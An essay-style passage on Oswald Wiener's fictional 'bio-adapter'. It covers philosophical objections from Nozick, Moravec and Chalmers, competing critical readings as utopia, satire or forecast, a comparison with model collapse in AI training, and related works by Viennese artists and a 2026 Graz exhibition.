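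The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested one reply in 2010. He suspected that people refuse to enter the machine because they are attached to the life they already have, so he asked students to imagine that they had been in it all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, only about half wanted to go. This weakens Nozick's argument, since more of them should have wanted to leave if people value reality for its own sake. It doesn't show that only satisfaction matters, because about half still wanted to leave, which would be pointless if nothing else mattered. The result also suggests that a contented wearer's wish to stay in the bio-adapter would be poor evidence that entering it was a good idea.

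Someone who leaves Nozick's machine after two years has the same body and broadly the same character, and can decide never to go back. Wiener's device dismantles the body and reshapes the wishes, so eventually there is no person left who could leave. Nozick also imagined a "transformation machine" that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. The bio-adapter is closer to this, except that the wearer doesn't choose what to become.

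This makes the claim about needs harder to defend. If a woman longs to play the piano well, the bio-adapter could give her the sensation of playing well or remove the longing. If all that counts is having no unmet needs, both are equally good, and so is sedating her until she wants nothing. Most people would reject that and say the needs have to be her own in some sense. But it is hard to call them her own if the device produces them.

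Wiener avoided the sedated version by letting the machine invent new needs. In the announcement of a 2026 lecture, Dany suggests that these needs would run out, because desires that refer only to themselves short-circuit until they die of "heat death". He compares this to training AI models on text or pictures that other models generated. With each round of training, more of the rare material disappears, and the output becomes narrower and stranger. Researchers call this Model Autophagy Disorder, or the Habsburg effect, after the inbred dynasty.

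The bio-adapter has a similar weakness, though the comparison is only an analogy. It learns what pleases the woman on the river lane from her reactions to things it has already shown her. Because she liked the heron, it could show her birds for years without discovering that she would have loved opera. It could add random surprises, as the Vienna Group did with the telephone directory, but some would disappoint her.

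### One piece at a time

The Austrian-born roboticist Hans Moravec had a more direct remedy for boredom. Seyringer (2014), in *Post-zerebrale Utopien*, quotes his suggestion that a mind running on a computer might begin by editing its own program so that it got bored far later than even the most studious human, and could then work calmly on the longest problems. A bio-adapter wearer with this setting would not need the heron.

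In *Mind Children* (1988) Moravec also described how a mind might move into a computer. Surgeons cut the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain and join the cut ends to an external computer. At first the computer only relays signals between the halves and monitors them to build a model of the person's mental activity. Later it adds its own messages, which give the person new knowledge and skills. As the brain fails in old age, the computer takes over each lost function, until the brain dies and the mind is entirely in the machine.

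This closely resembles what the bio-adapter does to the brain. A 1992 text by Moravec that Seyringer quotes is even closer. In it, a brain in a vat first controls artificial or simulated bodies, and then electronics replace its failing grey matter. Nothing shows that Moravec took the idea from Wiener. Both men thought of the brain as something that receives and sends signals, and they could have reached the idea independently.

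The argument that the person survives depends on replacing them in small steps. If a person survives when one nerve cell is replaced by a device that does the same job, they should also survive the next replacement, and no step stands out as the one that kills them.

A standard objection is that the same behaviour does not guarantee the same consciousness. Seyringer reports that the philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing a later book by Moravec and two other books, complained that their arguments relied on the Turing test and on faulty reasoning about consciousness. Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks to nothing as chips replace his brain, while his mouth goes on saying that he feels fine. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that such a patient, halfway through, would be wildly wrong about his own experience although his reasoning was intact, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

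Chalmers's reply has some force, but it gives the bio-adapter little support because it applies only if each new part does exactly what the old part did. Moravec's computer breaks this condition when it starts inserting messages, and Wiener's device breaks it almost from the beginning by switching beliefs on and off and supplying new wishes.

People do survive a good deal of change. When he was nearly eighty, Wiener told Dany that he no longer hated as he had when he wrote the novel. He put this down partly to age and partly to having tried to see himself through other people's eyes and disliking much of what he saw. He could examine what he saw and decide what to do about it. But the bio-adapter both changes the wearer's mind and supplies whatever the wearer would use to judge the change.

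Lem had distinguished changing the world from changing the person. In *Summa technologiae* (1964), he used the term phantomatics for creating artificial realities that people inside cannot tell from the ordinary one. A phantomatic machine works by feedback, as the bio-adapter does, but it leaves the personality alone, so a timid man who lives through Napoleon's battles in it remains timid. Lem called altering the brain itself cerebromatics. The German translation of his book appeared only in 1976, so Wiener probably had not read it when he wrote the appendix.

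Seyringer reproduces a 1995 chart in which Lem lists phantomatics (the creation of artificial worlds), making cyborgs and the self-directed evolution of the brain under separate headings. Wiener's device does something like all three in one continuous process, so a wearer who wanted only the artificial world would have trouble saying when to stop.

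## Utopia, satire or forecast: how readers have understood it

Readers disagree about why Wiener described the bio-adapter, even when they agree about what it does to its wearer. Some think he was looking for a way to escape being human, and others think he was mocking people who claimed to have found one. Wiener did little to settle the matter. When Cipani suggested interpretations to him during work on the Italian translation, he did not dispute them and suggested that the book allowed many.

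### The first readers

The earliest reactions were to the whole novel. In April 1969 the Austrian writer Peter Handke complained in *Der Spiegel* that Rowohlt had printed too few copies of a book that would perhaps set more in motion than any other of recent years. That August the German artist Joseph Beuys sent Wiener a postcard calling it one of the few books since 1945 worth reading. Others were appalled, including a study group member, quoted by Cipani, who had read a short excerpt and acknowledged Wiener's large vocabulary but would have stopped reading there and sent him to a psychiatrist.

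The novelist Herbert Rosendorfer called Wiener's book a born fossil in 1969. Mikuláš reports that four years later Rosendorfer described its readers as a few professors, some very keen students, one person writing a dissertation and a handful of eccentrics. Rowohlt had printed 28,000 copies by then, so either he underestimated the readership or many people bought the book without finishing it. Röller notes that Wiener, the "Public Enemy No. 1" of the 1960s, received the Grand Austrian State Prize for Literature in the late 1980s.

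### A way out of being human

The title of Horst Kurz's 1992 dissertation means "The Transcending of the Human Being in the 'bio-adapter'", which suggests that Wiener meant the device as an exit. The appendix partly supports this reading, since it promises immortality and contains no praise for the human body. Elsewhere in the novel, Wiener also gives reasons for wanting to leave. He writes that anarchy is not enough and that only anomie, the absence of any law, could satisfy. He also warns that anyone who cannot get along with the reality that language outlines sets himself against society, which will lock him up. Massimo Salgaro, another critic whom Mikuláš quotes, describes the novel as a flight from the identities that language prescribes.

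But the bio-adapter would be a strange refuge for this fugitive, because it prescribes its wearer's wishes, a degree of control that no language or police force has achieved. Early in the novel, Wiener claims the freedom to refuse and says that only refusal is unlimited. The bio-adapter leaves its wearer nothing to refuse and eventually removes the means of refusing.

Kurz's interpretation is less utopian than his title. In the passages Mikuláš quotes, Kurz places Wiener at the end of the Enlightenment and of its faith in progress, a faith that American culture and Marxism still proclaimed. He thinks much of industry is trying to build some kind of adapter because so many people want to escape reality. He also calls the device a metaphor for the present and writes that an adapter already surrounds us.

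Höllwerth offers a version that withstands these objections better. He wonders whether the novel's know-all narrator is really a disappointed romantic who longed for complete unity between mind and world, and turned to destruction when language, philosophy and science failed to provide it. On this view, the bio-adapter expresses a sincere wish, even if Wiener doesn't sincerely propose it. That would explain why he has the machine give the wearer exactly the unity a romantic might want, while destroying everything in the wearer that could have enjoyed it.

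### A distorting mirror

Cipani and Thomas Eder, who edited the 2013 reissue, see the device mainly as satire. According to Halle für Kunst's announcement of their 2026 talk in Graz, they read the novel as an essay that undermines and parodies itself. In this reading, politics, state administration and statistics have merged, and behaviourism has spread beyond psychology to become a general way of treating people. The bio-adapter is a "distorting mirror" of this development.

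A housing office, for example, knows its tenants through forms, complaints and satisfaction surveys. The bio-adapter is like an office with complete data on its only tenant, which can raise the satisfaction score by altering either the flat or the tenant. Cipani and Eder also think the novel shows how the system absorbs criticism. The bio-adapter would do this literally, by using complaints to determine what to adjust.

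Wiener's essay before the appendix is good evidence for the satirical reading of the bio-adapter. In the essay, he calls language, state and reality a "holy trinity" and quotes the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's remark that understanding stops where calculation begins. Much later, he confirmed the mockery when he told Dany that the "glue" with which physicists join incompatible simulations was the same cybernetic kind "that I make fun of" in the novel.

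Salgaro thinks the device could also be a description of capitalism. It does create needs in order to satisfy them, as advertisers do, and in 2014 Wiener blamed the conservative uses of cybernetics mostly on the American "profit mentality". But Wiener leaves out owners, prices and competition, which a satire of capitalism would probably include. The device describes the state better, especially as Wiener at first calls the wearer a "patient" rather than a "customer".

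The bio-adapter is hard to read as simple satire, because satire usually defends something against what it ridicules, and Wiener doesn't defend even the most obvious candidate, the free individual whom the machine destroys. On the first page of the foreword he tells the reader, "you consist only of plagiarisms". Halle für Kunst's text for the 2026 exhibition in Graz calls the bio-adapter "partly ironic", just after crediting Wiener with a radical critique of the humanist idea of the person. On this reading, the irony applies to the device and the people who might sell it, while Wiener seriously meant the claim that a person is a kind of automaton. This reading fits both his attacks on cybernetics and his later work, so "partly ironic" is probably the best short description of the appendix.

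### Attacking the reader

Höllwerth asks what the novel does to its readers. He thinks critics have become too hardened to be shocked by its violence because they treat it as a game with words, so he tries reading it as if some of the violence were real.

Höllwerth finds plenty of anger in the novel. Wiener insults Joyce, Mozart and Albert Schweitzer, and mocks future commentators by saying he writes "for the smartasses to come". He asks for a single word so that he can box the reader's ears with it, and boasts that any sentence is enough to bury this world under rubble. In "purim", a play within the novel, actors beat up well-known people from Viennese society, who wait to be beaten and don't hit back. Höllwerth also cites the critic Martin Kubaczek, who found the anger deadly serious and without the lightness of play.

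The bio-adapter then gets rid of human beings altogether, completing what the insults began. Höllwerth points out that this would also get rid of the novel, since a book means nothing without readers. He compares the narrator to a suicide attacker who takes all of humanity with him.

Höllwerth nevertheless concludes that the novel remains a dialogue. Wiener had remarked that art now only captures attention and has to be more forceful each time, until perhaps someone declares the Islamic State a work of art. Höllwerth replies that a real murder is not art, because art leaves its audience free to withdraw, question it and criticise it. He also thinks that by showing a language that only subjugates people, the novel lets readers imagine one that connects people.

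Readers' freedom to withdraw is an important difference between them and the bio-adapter's wearers, but readers of propaganda have it too. The way Wiener treats his readers is better evidence. According to the Complete Review, he opens the foreword by proposing to have an effect on others and to take sentences "the way you do pills", which could be the bio-adapter's own programme. Yet he keeps undermining that effect. On page fifty he prints a critique of the first forty-nine pages, and elsewhere he complains that the book is boring and stupid. Kurz observed that Wiener prevents any flow of reading from developing, and Mikuláš says he leaves readers who want coherence to starve. The bio-adapter does the opposite, giving its wearers whatever they want and never letting them notice how. Being insulted for 170 pages therefore prepares readers quite well to distrust a machine that flatters them.

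### A forecast of virtual reality and the internet

In his introduction to the 2014 interview, Dany credits Wiener with describing the unreality of the internet fifty years early. He tells Wiener that the bio-adapter "very precisely" predicts structures that came with social networks and Google Glass, spectacles with a small display. He is thinking of closed systems in which people look at the world and see only their own desires. In a 2013 announcement on Rhizome, the Viennese publisher TRAUMAWIEN similarly called the appendix perhaps the first sketch of a world completely governed by computing machines and simulation.

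The resemblance depends on which technology one chooses:

| What the bio-adapter does | Virtual-reality headset | Internet and social networks |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the surroundings | Replaces sight and sound until the user takes it off | Compete with the surroundings for attention |
| Learns from the wearer's reactions | Follows movements of the head and hands | Choose what to show from what the user looked at before |
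| Gives each wearer a private world | Can do so, but can also put several people in one scene | Connect people, while showing each a different selection |
| Changes what the wearer wants | Only through the content | Can do so through advertising and habit |
| Removes the body and takes over the brain | No | No |

Virtual reality matches the bio-adapter's enclosure, and social networks match its learning. Google Glass is a poor example because its display adds information to surroundings the wearer can still see. Nothing in the table matches the last row, which takes up much of Wiener's description. Wiener's editor Rolf Herken was more careful in 1996, when he said that cyberspace and virtual reality had popularized the idea in a form far removed from Wiener's vision.

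TRAUMAWIEN's claim of a "first" is also doubtful, since Lem had published his account of artificial realities in 1964. Mikuláš writes that Wiener's vision has come true with frightening exactness, but the passage he quotes from the essay is about computers taking over research and knowledge, which is a separate prediction from the suit and a much better one.

Wiener did not present himself as a prophet. When Dany praised the precision of the text, he replied that part of it was "pure fantasy". His fear that computers would preserve old ideas concerned a tendency he already saw in the 1960s, so later technologies that share it naturally resemble what he wrote.

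### Harm without hostility

The bio-adapter does its damage by serving its wearer well. It would be much safer if it worked poorly, because the wearer would then want to get out. It never turns against the wearer, unlike the machines in many stories, which often revolt. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone.

In Daniel Irrgang's note to Röller's essay, the device goes from making the world bearable to controlling the wearer without any betrayal. The woman on the river lane might complain about her knee, so the device replaces it. Then she worries about forgetting names, so it takes over her memory, and each improvement changes the person who has to approve the next one.

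It is not obvious that the bio-adapter harms its wearer. A defender could say that harm has to be bad for somebody, and that the only person concerned is delighted. If Höllwerth is right that the device liquidates the wearer in the end, it does harm her, because killing people harms them even when they are contented. If her consciousness survives, a critic has to point to things she has lost but doesn't miss, such as her friends and the ability to say no. People do reason this way about others. Few parents would want their child to live in perfect contentment under someone else's control, even if the child never found out.

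The appendix and the essay also contain evidence that the machine isn't benevolent. A patient under guardianship may not have asked for help, and Wiener told Dany only that the device speaks "in the manner of" a benevolent colleague. In the same conversation he compared it to a dandy, and if the comparison holds, its kindness is a technique. Wiener's dandy is a philosophical type who can't bear the thought that someone might explain him. He studies other people as sets of rules and tries to make them predictable while staying unpredictable himself.

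Halle für Kunst's guide to the Graz exhibition also uses the dandy, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It presents him as an observer of himself who thinks in fragments and so escapes the logic of the machine. Wiener's comparison allows for this reading, since he added that the dandy treats himself as a machine too, which makes "a small but crucial difference". The dandy examines himself, while the wearer of the bio-adapter is examined by the machine.

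Wiener also considered what might follow if machines no longer needed people. He told Dany that perhaps consciousness and meaning had been necessary for only one era in the evolution of the universe, and that neither had existed before it or would exist after it. Dany doubted that the machines' prospects were so good, and Wiener said he doubted it too.

### A loop that runs dry

Dany's lecture in August 2026 again presented the machine as more sinister. In the announcement, he describes it as a seductive helmet that softens its wearer's consciousness with personalised pleasures and then absorbs it. He says vampirism has often seemed a good metaphor for this, but he now places more emphasis on exhaustion and on the comparison with AI models that train on other models' output.

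Such models lose variety when the text they learn from happens to leave out rare things. Suppose one sentence in a hundred in a collection of human writing mentions opera. A model that learns from a hundred sentences picked at random has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no mention of opera. If it sees none, it will write nothing about opera, and neither will a second model that learns only from the first. Real models learn from vastly more text, but rare things can disappear from them in the same way. Adding fresh human writing in each round would reintroduce the subject.

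At first, the wearer's body supplies the bio-adapter with reactions that it did not plan and has to deal with, such as when she catches a cold, sleeps badly or gets hungry at an odd hour. The device cuts off this supply as it replaces her organs. Dany's analogy is therefore weak for the early stages and becomes stronger towards the end, when the consciousness has only its own products to work with.

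Even then, the wearer may not notice the deterioration. People notice it in a language model because they can compare its output with human writing, but she has nothing to compare her world with. The device could also lower her expectations as her world became less varied, so that she enjoyed the same walk for ever. To conclude that her desires would die, Dany must also claim that desire depends on something outside itself. That may well be true of people, but the behaviour of language models is no evidence for it. The lecture's title also mentions hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. This comparison fails at the end of the process, because by then there is no outside world for the wearer's experiences to misrepresent.

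In 2014 Dany returned to the image of heat death, a state in which nothing further can happen, and told Wiener he thought a whole society was drifting towards it. Wiener agreed. He pointed to poor immigrants in European cities as people whom the feedback loop had not absorbed, although he doubted whether those left outside would produce anything new. He was more hopeful than Dany about the bio-adapter itself, because he thought it could serve as an experimental workshop.

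The two dangers are hard to combine. A device that absorbs people by serving them has to keep pleasing them, and if it exhausts their desires, it has failed at its only purpose.

### The bio-adapter among artists

Walter Pichler's 1967 helmet, *TV-Helm (Tragbares Wohnzimmer)*, or "TV helmet (portable living room)", is the closest parallel from Wiener's circle. Wiener told Dany that Pichler and the architect Hans Hollein had declared everything to be architecture, as he himself had declared everything to be language. If the purpose of a building is to control what reaches the person inside, both the helmet and the bio-adapter are architecture. But wearers can take the helmet off, and it has no feedback, so its television shows them all the same broadcast and cannot detect whether they are bored.

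Other Viennese architects were building similar devices. In 1967 the group Haus-Rucker-Co made the *Mind Expander*, a seat for two people under a plastic dome, and in 1968 the *Environment Transformer*, headgear that changed how the wearer saw and heard their surroundings. Like Pichler's work, these devices altered only the user's senses.

Later artists have mostly worked with the book. In 2013 TRAUMAWIEN produced an unauthorised replica of the first edition in sixty numbered copies for a gallery in Vienna. According to the announcement on Rhizome, a separately hired "virtual assistant" transcribed and signed each copy, so people did work a scanner could have done to reproduce a book about machines that take over human functions. The ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe, has held a panel discussion on the bio-adapter and automata theory, according to ZKM's *Oswald Wiener*.

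The exhibition *A.rtificial I.ntrospection O.* ran in Graz from 20 May to 6 September 2026. Its curators, Sandro Droschl and Franca Zitta, showed Wiener's contemporaries, including VALIE EXPORT, Maria Lassnig and Dieter Roth, alongside younger artists such as Josh Kline. They also included a large photographic print of Pichler's helmet. In its text, Halle für Kunst declines to set art against technology, arguing that both encode and transmit information. It also asks whether observing oneself might be a last form of agency.

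The public programme began on Thursday 28 May, more than four years after Wiener's death, with a staged reading of "purim" by the collective Planetenparty Prinzip. Wiener's instructions, which the Complete Review quotes, call for a performance during his lifetime but in his absence, preferably on a Friday and without fail at eight in the evening.
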